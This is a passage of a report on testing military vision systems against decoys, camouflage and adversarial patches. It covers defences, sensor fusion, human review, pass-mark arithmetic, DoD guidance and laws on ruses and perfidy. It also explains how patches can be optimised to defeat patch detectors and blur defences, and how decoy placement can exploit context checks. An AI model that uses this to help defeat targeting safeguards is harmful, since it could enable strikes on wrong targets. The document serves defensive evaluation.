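Saha and colleagues, whose corner patch made YOLOv2 miss objects the patch did not touch, tried several ways to weaken the influence of context. In one, they cut labelled objects out of photographs, pasted each at the same position in another photograph chosen at random, and blurred the edges. They then trained YOLOv2 on these pictures, in which the background no longer helps to predict the object.

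They also limited how far the detector can look. Shrinking the filters in the last layers does this crudely. A gentler method, Grad-Defense, keeps the network's design and adds a term to the training loss. For each detection, the program measures how strongly the confidence y depends on each position (i, j) of a middle layer, where A is the layer's output and k numbers its channels:

β(i, j) = Σₖ |∂y/∂A(i, j, k)|

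It scales these values so that they add up to 1, then rewards the network for the share inside the detection's box. The permitted region therefore grows with the object, whereas small filters set the same limit for every object.

The table gives mAP on ordinary pictures and on pictures with a patch computed for each class of object.

| Training method | Ordinary pictures | With patch | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
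| **Standard** | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.61 |
| **Random backgrounds** | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.32 |
| **Small filters** | 59.55 | 59.57 | None |
| **Grad-Defense** | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.25 |
| **Training on patched pictures** | 70.47 | 50.47 | 20.00 |

Grad-Defense gave the best score under attack and lowered the score on ordinary pictures by less than one point. It only roughly halved the patch's effect, probably because positions inside the box in a middle layer still take in some pixels from outside. Training on patched pictures lowered the scores both under attack and on ordinary pictures. A version with more thorough patches took almost six days and did even worse.

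The loss in average precision varied greatly between classes. Small filters lowered it from 77 to 43 on sofas and from 88 to 55 on trains, but only from 50 to 43 on bottles, because their narrow view cannot cover a large object. Random backgrounds lowered it by 20 points on chairs, 18 on potted plants and 15 on bottles, but did not lower it on aeroplanes.

Ignoring the background can make small or half-hidden targets harder to detect, because their own pixels provide little evidence. Suppose a netted tank's appearance is four times as likely when a tank is present as when one is not. In a dug-in position where the prior odds of a tank are 1 to 2, the probability of a tank is 67%. A detector that ignores the setting has to use the average odds over all places. If those are 1 to 20, the probability is 17%, and the detector misses the tank. The class results fit this explanation only loosely.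 With random backgrounds, the score fell 17 points for dogs, which often fill much of a photograph, and one point for dining tables, which are usually half covered. A tester should therefore report the drop in performance by target size and by how much of the target is visible.

Like the netted tank, a crude dummy in the same position looks little like a tank but sits where one would be expected. A detector that ignores context should therefore reject the dummy but also miss the real tank. A good dummy would still deceive it, and a patch on the target might too, because the patch lies inside the box. Saha and colleagues did not test any decoys.

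Radar recognizers may lose less by ignoring the background. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reports that two networks recognized MSTAR vehicles less accurately as images included more of the surrounding ground, and proposes a training method that discourages learning from that ground. Shaya's networks also did better on unfamiliar scenes when given only the vehicle.

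### Checking that an object fits its scene

A scene-consistency check uses context to test whether a detection fits its surroundings. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) adds one to Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions that may contain objects and then classifies them. The program compares each region with the other regions and the whole scene, and records the region's own features and how much the comparison changed them. Each class has its own auto-encoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild these records from clean pictures. If a sticker makes the detector call a stop sign a speed-limit sign, the speed-limit auto-encoder rebuilds the record badly, and the program flags the region.

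Li and colleagues tested a defense against stickers and digital noise meant to hide objects, change their labels or create false objects. They measured the chance that an altered region has a larger reconstruction error than a clean one, where guessing gives 0.5. The defense scored 0.869 to 0.989. Using only each region's own features, it scored 0.810 to 0.976, and adding the explicit comparison with the scene improved the score by less than 0.08 in every case. A region's own features already include some context because the detector's receptive field extends beyond the region.

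The added comparison mattered more when false alarms had to be rare. On 1,000 altered stop signs, the check produced these results:

| Clean regions wrongly flagged | Altered signs found, own features only | Altered signs found, full check |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 33% | 54% |
| **1%** | 64% | 74% |
| **10%** | 91% | 93% |

The false alarm rate is per region, so a rate of 1% means an average of one false alarm in a picture with 100 clean regions. Li and colleagues added the stickers digitally, and the attacker knew the detector but did not optimise against the check. The check generally worked better in pictures with many objects, so it may work less well for a lone vehicle in a field.

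A physical decoy is harder to flag than a sticker that makes a recognizer detect an object on empty ground. The decoy's features may resemble a tank's, so only a mismatch with its surroundings would expose it. A check for such mismatches might catch a dummy tank in the middle of a lake, or the lone Russian decoys in the open that Business Insider described, but it would miss a dummy in a dug-in position.

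The invented detection rates from the two-by-two decoy test illustrate the imbalance. Suppose a check discards 5% of reports in the expected setting and 70% in the unexpected one, whatever the object is.

| | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| **Decoy, expected setting** | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| **Real vehicle, expected setting** | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| **Decoy, unexpected setting** | 0.35 | 0.11 |
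| **Real vehicle, unexpected setting** | 0.60 | 0.18 |

Checking whether an object fits its surroundings has almost no effect on a well-placed decoy, and an operator may trust the decoy more because it passed. The check mainly harms detection of real vehicles in unusual places, so an adversary could hide a tank by parking it among lorries. The check does less harm if it sends doubtful reports to a person instead of deleting them. Researchers have also published attacks designed to pass such checks, including *ADC* (2021).

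### Finding the patch itself

An optimised patch often looks unlike anything else in the picture, so a second detector can search for it. For *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) trained such a detector on satellite pictures containing ten patches from earlier research, including TNO's aircraft patches. On new pictures with the same ten patches, it scored 0.999 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Van Etten's summary, *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, concludes that patches this easy to find are not much of a concern even if they confuse aircraft detectors. But an adversary is unlikely to use only patterns from the defender's training set.

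In a harder test in the same article, Van Etten computed 24 patches, many of them partly transparent, to hide cars, vans, lorries and buses in drone pictures. He trained a detector on ten of the patches and tested it on all 24. Its mean F1 was 0.68, compared with 0.55 for the vehicle detector on unpatched vehicles and 0.38 on patched ones. On average, the patches were therefore easier to detect than the vehicles they covered.

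The patch detector averaged 0.75 on the ten patches used in training and 0.64 on the 14 others. It scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on two black-and-white patches, and without them its average on the unfamiliar patches was 0.73. It therefore worked well on new patches that resembled the training patches, but almost completely missed two that did not. One of those two also lowered the vehicle detector's F1 to 0.25, the lowest for any of the 24 patches. Larger and more opaque patches generally hid vehicles better but were easier to detect.

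An adversary who knows about the patch detector can compute a pattern that fools it too. Saha and colleagues trained a network that recognised their corner patches with 98.27% accuracy. When they included this network in the patch's optimisation, the network's accuracy fell to 5.54%, and the new patches harmed YOLOv2 nearly as much as the originals. Blurring the picture raised mAP under attack from 56.24 to 71.53, but mAP fell to 53.25 when they computed patches that accounted for the blur.

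Other defences remove the patch before the detector runs. Zheng, Sun and colleagues compared 11 defences on pictures of pedestrians in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), using 94 patches computed against 11 detectors. Without a defence, average precision for detecting people was 30.74. The table gives results for five of the defences. The worst case is the lowest score for any combination of attack and detector.

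| Defence | Average precision | Worst case | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NutNet** | 76.53 | 55.79 | 0.07 s |
| **PAD** | 76.12 | 40.99 | About 30 s |
| **NAPGuard** | 75.94 | 46.93 | 0.46 s |
| **LGS** | 71.58 | 29.55 | 0.83 s |
| **SAC** | 60.88 | 20.62 | 0.04 s |

NutNet looks for regions of a picture that differ statistically from clean images, and it is the most practical of the three leading defences because it is fast. PAD divides the picture into segments and looks for ones that do not belong. It is too slow for live video, but it remained largely effective when the attacker knew about it, while SAC was easy to defeat. LGS smooths areas of abrupt colour change, and attackers can weaken it by making the patch smoother.

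NAPGuard outlined patches most accurately, but NutNet did more to stop the attacks. Zheng and colleagues therefore advise judging a defence by how well the detector finds the protected object rather than by how well the defence finds the patch. They also tested two methods with mathematical guarantees, which hold only if the defender correctly assumes the number and size of the patches. Against a single patch on YOLOv3, these methods scored about 69, compared with 87 for NutNet.

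Patches that resemble ordinary pictures were harder to remove but did less harm. For one group of these patches, average precision was 73.48 without a defence, and PAD, the most successful of six defences, raised it by less than ten points. Retraining three defences on the new collection of patches improved average precision by 15.09 points overall. Against one kind of patch left out of that training, average precision rose from 4.17 to 71.29 with SAC, but only from 18.29 to 22.36 with another defence.

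Zheng and colleagues also photographed printed patches at distances of up to 9 m. In these tests, PAD did worse than many competing methods because it mistook people for patches and erased them. A patch remover could make the same mistake with a striped lorry or a vehicle under a patterned net, hiding it from the recognizer as the adversary intended. Flagging a suspected patch for a person to examine avoids this risk. None of these methods addresses an ordinary decoy, which carries no optimised pattern.

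### Adding a second sensor

A decoy or camouflage scheme that works in visible light may fail against heat, radar or polarization sensors. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, mounted three kinds of camera on a drone and photographed model vehicles in woodland, grassland and built-up areas. An infrared camera recorded heat. A multispectral camera recorded 25 narrow bands of red and near-infrared light, which help distinguish materials. A polarization camera recorded the direction in which light waves vibrate, which depends partly on the surface that reflected them.

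A separate YOLOv5 detector processed each camera's picture. The program then mapped the boxes onto a common view and accepted an object if at least two detectors agreed, or if one had a confidence above 0.75.

| Camera | Precision | Recall | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Infrared** | 0.873 | 0.522 | 0.731 |
| **Multispectral** | 0.923 | 0.586 | 0.757 |
| **Polarization** | 0.917 | 0.616 | 0.772 |
| **All three, by vote** | 0.899 | 0.704 | 0.827 |

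The vote found more of the vehicles than any single camera did. Wang and colleagues say it also suppresses false alarms, but its precision was slightly lower than two of the individual cameras' precision. Infrared missed a metal tank, probably because bare metal emits little heat radiation and reflects its surroundings. The multispectral detector falsely reported plastic vehicles in woodland and mixed vegetation.

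The system took only 16 milliseconds per set of pictures on the drone's computer, so the main drawbacks are the extra cameras and the need to align them. The vehicles filled only about 0.01% to 0.03% of the picture, so a small misalignment could stop the cameras' boxes from overlapping. The program enlarges small boxes to allow for this. Without that step, mean average precision (mAP) fell from 0.827 to 0.260, far below the score of any single camera.

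This experiment comes close to a decoy test because it put metal and plastic tanks in separate classes, and did the same for missile vehicles, so the detectors had to tell the materials apart to score well. But Wang and colleagues do not report how often the detectors mistook a plastic tank for a metal one, which is the figure a tester needs. The model vehicles were also much smaller than real ones and had no running engines. *Hyperspectral Imaging* (2025) reviews a related technique that records many more bands and describes it as particularly valuable for detecting camouflage and synthetic materials, but does not test it on decoys.

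How much a vote among sensors helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three sensors accepts 90% of real tanks and 30% of decoys, independently of the others. If at least two must agree, the system accepts 97% of real tanks and 22% of decoys. If all three must agree, it accepts only 3% of decoys, but also only 73% of real tanks.

A good decoy breaks the assumption that sensors err independently. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) describes inflatable tanks that imitate both heat and radar returns. If one decoy in five fools every sensor, no voting rule can reject more than 80% of decoys. The recognizers may also share a reliance on context. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) found that radar recognizers trained on MSTAR had overfitted to the background, and that similar backgrounds in the training and test images normally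 hide the problem. If a camera's detector and a radar recognizer have both learned that tanks occupy dug-in positions, they agree partly because of the position.

A test on a civilian car shows more clearly that a second sensor can expose a false object. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), mirrors made a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, report a vehicle that was not there. A thermal camera showed that the supposed vehicle was the same temperature as the ground. The paper warns that hot weather can remove the temperature contrast between a real vehicle and the ground, and that a simple cross-check could discard a real obstacle that the lidar detects in the dark but an ordinary camera misses. A military system could discard a cold tank under a net in the same way.

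### Watching for longer

A rough calculation illustrates the U.S. Army's old warning about dummies that never move. If a real launcher has a 30% chance of moving each day, the chance that it stays put for five days is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A dummy that nobody moves is certain to stay put, so five days without movement multiply the odds that an object is a dummy rather than a real launcher by about six.

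The owner of a dummy launcher can make watching for movement less informative by moving the dummy. Forces News reports that inflatable decoys made by Viktor Talanov take minutes to set up, are easy to reposition and contain a heat source. If the crew moves its dummy on 20% of days, there is a 33% chance that it stays still for five days, and seeing no movement in that time makes a dummy only twice as likely as before. Waiting also gives a real launcher five days to fire or leave.

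Observing a target for a few seconds can expose different deceptions. A painted aircraft shows no height as a drone passes overhead, and a patch that works from one angle may fail from another. RAND's point about following a patched vehicle in video relies on the same effect. No published experiment appears to have measured how much better a recognizer separates real vehicles from decoys when it observes them for longer. An exercise could measure this by scoring the same system after one frame, one pass and several days.

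### Retraining on captured examples

Retraining helps a detector recognize vehicles whose appearance was unfamiliar, at least until the adversary changes the paint. Stein and colleagues found that it need not harm performance on ordinary vehicles. Their detector scored 86.6 mAP on uncamouflaged vehicles before training with computer-generated camouflage and 87.7 afterwards.

The benefit depended on how well the generated pictures matched the real camouflage. For foliage, mAP rose from 54.1 to 74.2, and for netting from 60.4 to 74.8. For multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised covering that the image generator imitated badly, mAP fell from 75.4 to 70.9. Stein and colleagues then adjusted the generator using 14 photographs of the real covering, each paired with a version from which they had digitally removed it. The score rose to 76.5, and to 79.8 when generated pictures made up half of the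 training set, but that larger share lowered the score across all camouflage from 67.5 to 64.9. The test used only 69 pictures of multi-spectral camouflage and the results varied between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Even so, a few photographs of a covering can evidently help a developer generate useful training pictures.

In March 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry announced that Ukrainian and allied companies could train targeting models on millions of drone videos without taking possession of them (DroneXL, 2026). Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* describes Avengers Labs, the ministry's platform for training on battlefield data. However, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) judged that drones using machine learning could not adjust to battlefield conditions without human intelligence and fine-tuning.

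If a labeller mistakes a dummy for a tank in battlefield footage, retraining on that footage teaches the detector to report similar dummies as tanks. Developers can reduce this problem by using only confirmed examples and labelling decoys as a separate class. Footage of real tanks in their usual positions can also strengthen the detector's association between tanks and those settings. Developers can reduce this effect by including decoys and real vehicles from the same kinds of place.

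Adding a separate decoy class may lead the detector to label real vehicles as decoys, as Tang and colleagues' first radar network often did. No published test has shown how well retraining on some captured decoys works against new designs. The tester should keep at least one decoy design out of training and report the detector's results on that design separately, along with the share of real vehicles the detector labels as decoys.

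### Human review

A person can use information the detector lacks, such as a report of recent firing or an earlier photograph of the same place. Yurii Myronenko, inspector general at Ukraine's defence ministry, told UNITED24 Media that AI detects a target and recommends engagement, but the operator decides whether to engage.

The evidence that people recognise decoys comes from individual cases. Ukraine's 42nd Brigade identified the dummy Kozerog, and the Russian unit near the Dnieper said it recognised Ukrainian dummies. Business Insider reports that a drone with good cameras could easily expose a lone tank decoy in the open. But Kyiv Post relays a Czech blogger's claim that Russia fired a $3 million Iskander missile at an inflatable M270 rocket launcher. Nobody has published how many decoys reviewers accepted as real or how many real vehicles they rejected as decoys.

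An exercise could measure both, and the difference might be large. In the invented decoy test, the detector reported 90% of real vehicles and 80% of decoys in the expected setting. Suppose the test had equal numbers of real vehicles and decoys, and a reviewer then accepted 95% of the reported real vehicles and 30% of the reported decoys. The review would raise the share of reports that are real vehicles from 53% to 78%, but lower the share of real vehicles found from 90% to 86%.

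Reviewing 200 reports at 20 seconds each takes about 67 minutes. A tester should give reviewers the same time limit and picture quality they would have in service.

Reviewing the detector's reports cannot reveal a vehicle it missed, so people have to examine a random sample of the pictures in which it found nothing. If one such picture in 500 contains a hidden vehicle, a reviewer has to examine about 1,500 pictures for a 95% chance that at least one of them contains a vehicle. At 20 seconds each, that takes more than eight hours, and the reviewer may still miss the vehicle.

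## Setting a pass mark and reporting the result

A recognizer that detects 90% of real vehicles and mistakes 80% of decoys for real ones may be good enough to choose pictures for an analyst but unfit to guide a munition. CNAS (2025), a US defence think tank, warns that technical measures "may not correlate directly to operational performance". A pass mark therefore has to be based on what the recognizer will be used for and the consequences of each kind of error.

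### What each error costs

When a detector flags pictures for an analyst, each false detection wastes the time spent checking one picture. At 20 seconds each, an analyst can check 1,440 pictures in an eight-hour shift. A missed detection is usually worse, because nobody looks at the picture unless someone samples the rejects. If finding a real vehicle is worth an hour of the analyst's time, checking flagged pictures is worthwhile as long as more than one in 180 shows a real vehicle. The pass mark for this job should require a high detection rate for real vehicles and limit false detections to the number analysts have time to check.

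Most of the ground in a wide-area search is empty, so even a low rate of false detections can produce many false reports. Suppose a detector searches 1,000 square kilometres in 4,000 pictures, and a drone flies out to check every report. If 1% of the pictures produce a false detection, the drone has 40 false reports to check. If the area contains ten real targets and the detector finds nine of them, only 18% of the reports are real. At 15 minutes per check, the false reports take ten hours of flying. A missed target stays hidden until the next search, which could be hours or weeks away. The pass mark for a wide-area search should therefore limit both missed targets and false detections per square kilometre.

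A munition in its last seconds of flight has no time to check a target again. It is usually wasted if it finds no target and always wasted if it hits a decoy, in which case the side that fired it may also wrongly record a target as destroyed. Hitting a civilian vehicle is far worse than either, and no saving in munitions can make up for it, so that error needs its own limit. A munition that can circle and try again loses little by rejecting a doubtful object, so it can use a higher confidence threshold.

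The pass mark for a munition should apply to whole approaches rather than to single frames. At 30 frames a second, a detector processes 90 frames in a three-second approach. If one frame is enough to select a target, a false detection rate of 0.1% per frame becomes 8.6% per approach when errors are independent, and less when they cluster.

### The number of decoys

Suppose an area contains R real targets and N decoys, and the detector reports a share d of the targets and a share f of the decoys. Ignoring other false detections, the share of its reports that are real is

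P = R × d / (R × d + N × f)

The table assumes 100 real targets and uses the invented rates for the expected setting, which are 0.90 for real vehicles and 0.80 for decoys. The last column includes the effect of the reviewer from the earlier example, who accepts 95% of the reported real vehicles and 30% of the reported decoys.

| Decoys present | Real targets reported | Decoys reported | Share real | Share real after review |
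|---|---|---|---|---|
| **40** | 90 | 32 | 74% | 90% |
| **100** | 90 | 80 | 53% | 78% |
| **300** | 90 | 240 | 27% | 54% |

If the user requires at least half of the reports to be real, the detector alone passes with 40 decoys and fails with 300, although the detector itself is unchanged. It would pass with up to 112 decoys per 100 real targets, so an adversary can make it fail by deploying more than that.

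How much this matters depends on how the reports are used. An analyst needs 41 minutes to check the 122 reports in the first case and 110 minutes to check the 330 in the last, which is tolerable. An army that fired one munition at every report would use 1.4 munitions per real target reported in the first case and 3.7 in the last.

A pass mark written as a share of correct reports is therefore incomplete unless it states a number of decoys. It is better to turn the requirement into a limit on the decoy acceptance rate:

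f ≤ (R/N) × d × (1 − P)/P

With 300 decoys, 100 targets and P set at one half, f can be at most 0.30. A tester can measure f without knowing N, the number of decoys the enemy owns, and intelligence staff can supply a range for N.

A capable adversary would also choose the settings, placing decoys where the detector is more likely to report a target and real vehicles where it is less likely to. In the invented test, the detector then finds 60% of the real vehicles and still reports 80% of the decoys as real, so with 300 decoys only 20% of its reports are of real vehicles. An average over all four conditions would hide this, so the pass mark should apply to the worst combination the adversary can arrange.

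### What the report must contain

The figures below are invented, but they show the minimum a reader needs to judge a result. Each row covers 200 independent images, and the detector's working threshold is 0.5. The "found" column gives the share of images in which the detector reported a military vehicle, followed by a 95% interval.

| Condition | Trial | Median score | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real vehicle, expected setting** | Full size | 0.84 | 0.90 (0.85–0.93) |
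| **Real vehicle, unexpected setting** | Full size | 0.56 | 0.60 (0.53–0.67) |
| **Decoy, expected setting** | Full size | 0.71 | 0.80 (0.74–0.85) |
| **Decoy, unexpected setting** | Full size | 0.38 | 0.35 (0.29–0.42) |
| **Unfamiliar paint, expected setting** | Full size | 0.59 | 0.65 (0.58–0.71) |
| **Control patch, expected setting** | Digital | 0.69 | 0.80 (0.74–0.85) |
| **Optimised patch, black-box** | Digital | 0.53 | 0.55 (0.48–0.62) |
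| **Optimised patch, white-box** | Digital | 0.31 | 0.30 (0.24–0.37) |

This layout separates the three causes. Moving the real vehicle to an unexpected setting lowers the score by 0.30, and unfamiliar paint in the expected setting lowers it by 0.25. The presence of the control patch alone lowers it by 0.10, and the optimised pattern lowers it by a further 0.50 in the white-box test and 0.25 in the black-box test. A developer could not tell from a single figure for "performance under deception" which of these to fix.

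The trial column matters because a digital result may not hold outdoors, as with Du and colleagues' ground strips. The patch results in the invented table are only digital, so they can't show whether the detector withstands printed patches. The report should also include a digital baseline without a patch, because comparing a digital result with a full-size one isn't fair. Here that baseline is also assumed to be 0.90.

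The report should give scores and detection rates together because they can lead to different conclusions, as they did in Woo and Lee's re-run. It should also state the threshold and include the raw scores so that later users can recalculate the result with a different threshold. If the detector will search large areas, the report should list false detections elsewhere in each image in a separate column.

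The intervals show whether a pass is secure. If the mark for real vehicles is 0.88, a result of 0.90 with an interval extending down to 0.85 does not show that the detector passes. Requiring the unfavourable end of the interval to meet the mark puts the burden of proof on the developer. The intervals must be wider if images share a site or a clip.

Even so, uncertainty about the number of decoys may matter more than uncertainty about the detector's measured rates. With 300 decoys, the share of real reports is 25% at the least favourable ends of both intervals and 30% at the most favourable ends. If the enemy might have anywhere from 40 to 300 decoys, the share could be anywhere from 74% to 27%. A report that gives precise rates but guesses the number of decoys should show the result for several numbers of decoys.

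### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed official text on testing is the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire tests of systems that use AI. It focuses on models trained on labelled examples, which include most target detectors, and excludes generative AI.

Two of its provisions directly concern deception, but only one is mandatory. Tests of the model "may include" its performance in "operationally relevant conditions, including in the presence of adversarial attacks". Live-fire testing, which concerns survivability and lethality, "must" include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". The glossary defines evasion as "a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive AI systems" to get round their function or produce inaccurate results, which is broad enough to cover a decoy, a patch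 or a coat of paint. But a tool that only points analysts to images may never go through live-fire testing, in which case the mandatory provision would not apply to it.

The manual contains no numerical pass mark and no procedure for decoys or camouflage. Test plans must include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, tailored to the mission. Precision depends on the mix of targets and decoys in the test set, as P does. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is just as sensitive to that mix. In the invented example, it falls from 70% with 40 decoys to 38% with 300. A contractor could therefore meet a precision or accuracy requirement by supplying a test set with few decoys.

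Other provisions require testers to hold back an independent set of images that developers never see, which should include out-of-distribution examples. Programme managers must give testers access to the model's technical specifications and its training data, which testers can use to work out which backgrounds the detector relies on. Test organisations also work with the programme manager on contract terms for access to the model's architecture and trained parameters, which a white-box test requires. This access is much easier to obtain before the contract is signed.

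Other US documents are more general. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists adversarial testing among its methods for testing during development. The department's directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), aims to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. It was last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The original 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, named "jamming, spoofing, decoys" among the causes of failure. US policy has therefore treated decoys as a possible cause of unintended engagements for over a decade, but has not specified how many decoys a recognizer may mistake for targets.

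The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires the ministry's AI to follow principles that include reliability and the mitigation of harm, and gives guidance on safety, security and assurance. A tester can present decoy trials as evidence of reliability. NATO's principles, as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. That wording determines who is responsible for a system but does not specify what a tester should put in front of the camera.

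### When a retest is due

Under the US manual, a test strategy must include a monitoring plan identifying "changes to design or environment" that may call for more testing. Programme managers must also set the criteria for testing after a system enters service. The amount of work needed to retest a system against deception depends on what has changed.

The tester should rerun the whole set of tests when the model's weights change, including patterns newly optimised against the new version. The same applies when the model is compressed to fit a smaller processor, since compression can change its behaviour, which evaluators should consider according to the manual. A new camera or a different operating height changes how large and sharp the target looks, and affects every row of the table. If the adversary introduces a new decoy or paint scheme, the tester can start with the rows that involve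 it. A lower confidence threshold or a different number of decoys requires a recalculation from the raw scores. Changing the number of decoys alters P but neither of the measured rates.

In the example, the user could set an alarm at 112 decoys per 100 targets, where fewer than half of the reports are real. The alarm should sound earlier if the count is uncertain.

The user should not always withdraw a recognizer that fails a retest. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, points out that an adversary may not care which errors it causes, as long as the user loses faith in the system and shuts it down. The manual provides for a return to an earlier version or a safer mode when a fielded system performs badly. For a target recognizer, a safer mode might have a person check every report. The tester should measure performance in that mode in advance, because the user will need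 it at short notice.

### Ruses, verification and precautions

Using decoys is normally lawful. Article 37(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) permits ruses of war. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, lists the article's examples as "camouflage, decoys, mock operations, and misinformation". The United States is not a party to the protocol, but the rule is also customary law. Anyone using a recognizer therefore has to expect decoys, and can't treat them as unfair tactics that excuse a bad strike.

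Article 57 requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and refrain from attacks that would cause excessive harm. Article 58 requires the defender to take precautions to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks. A dummy launcher in an empty field raises little difficulty, but one beside an occupied block of flats may draw a missile towards the residents. The attacker's duties remain even if the defender breaches its own.

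During verification, a detector's reliance on surroundings becomes a legal risk as well as a technical one. Suppose a lorry has an appearance that is three times as common among military lorries as among civilian ones. In a town where one lorry in ten is military, the probability that this one is military is 25%. Beside a dug-in position where nine in ten are military, it is 96%. A detector that has learned those odds will report every lorry with that appearance beside the position as military, including the 4% that are civilian.

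The odds that a lorry near the position is military can also change after training. If residents return and half of the lorries there are now civilian, the true probability that a high-scoring lorry is military falls to 75%, but the detector's score does not change. An operator can make the problem worse by treating the score as evidence about the vehicle alone and then adding the suspicious location, which counts the location twice.

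The tester can check for this error without decoys by photographing civilian lorries, tractors and ambulances beside military positions, then the same vehicles in a town. As in the two-by-two test, a difference in error rate between the two places shows that the recognizer relies on the setting. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 independent images with no errors.

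### When deceiving a recognizer counts as an attack

Legal scholars disagree about who is responsible when a pattern makes an autonomous weapon strike the wrong thing. Kwik notes in *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* that little has been written on the question, and no treaty rule was written for it. The user of the weapon remains the attacker if the deception is only a countermeasure, but if the deception is itself an attack, the side that created it must also verify what will be hit and weigh the expected harm to civilians.

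For Kwik, whether a pattern counts as an attack depends on what the deceiver intended or could foresee. A pattern meant to make a weapon fire on its own side, or on civilians, is an attack. A pattern that makes the weapon detect tanks where there are none, so that it wastes ammunition, is an attack if harm is reasonably foreseeable, which is more likely in a town than in an open field. A pattern that merely hides a vehicle is generally not an attack, although Kwik allows that it could be considered one if it seriously damages the enemy's military capacity.

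The Oslo Manual, a 2020 statement of the law by a group of experts, is narrower on hacking. Responsibility passes to someone who directs a weapon at chosen targets or intends it to strike indiscriminately. Someone who only foresees indiscriminate strikes may breach the duties of care towards civilians but does not become the attacker. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, similarly distinguishes taking control of a weapon from a "parry" that turns its violence away from the intended object.

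Kwik goes further, arguing that even a careful user may be unable to spot an optimised pattern before it takes effect, which would leave nobody in a position to protect civilians. The argument is strongest for patterns that people cannot notice and weaker for a plywood tank, which a reviewer may recognise and which Article 37(2) plainly covers. Kwik's framework applies to countermeasures designed specifically to exploit AI, but a crude dummy placed to exploit a detector's reliance on treelines could be both such a countermeasure and an ordinary decoy.

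Foreseeability also matters for the weapon's user, who in Kwik's account is responsible only for deceptions that are foreseeable and identifiable. If a test report records that a detector mistakes civilian lorries beside dug-in positions for military ones, a commander who has the report can hardly claim that the error was unforeseeable.

### When deceiving a machine is perfidy

Article 37(1) prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, which means inviting an enemy to believe that the law protects someone, "with intent to betray that confidence". *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (Velenczei, 2025) gives the example of feigning surrender under a white flag. Painting a red cross on a lorry and attacking from it would also qualify. A pattern that means nothing to a person but makes a recognizer label the lorry "ambulance" is harder to classify.

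In 2024, Kwik preferred the view that only a person can be deceived in this sense, because a machine just executes its programming. The case for perfidy would be stronger if the false label misled a human operator into calling off a strike. In 2026, Kwik, Samuel White and Dora Velenczei took a broader position in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*. They argue that a system relies on a protected signal, in the sense that matters, when that signal leads it to withhold an otherwise lawful attack. If the law allowed such deception, the armies whose systems respected protected status most faithfully would be the easiest to exploit, and would have a reason to make their systems ignore that status.

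The later argument fits the purpose of the rule better, since wounded people in a real ambulance lose their protection whether the enemy stops trusting its eyes or its software. But White, Kwik and Velenczei limit it to cases where someone deliberately simulates protected status and the betrayal causes human harm. A tank that drives away after a recognizer happens to label it "ambulance" would not meet their definition.

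Intent is difficult to prove from images, but a tester can preserve some of the evidence. For every military vehicle that a system fails to report, the tester should record whether the system gave no label, a wrong military label, or a protected label such as "ambulance". If an optimised pattern repeatedly produces the protected label and control patches do not, the pattern is the cause. Investigators would still need to determine whether the pattern's designer wanted that label or only wanted to stop the system from labelling the vehicle "tank".
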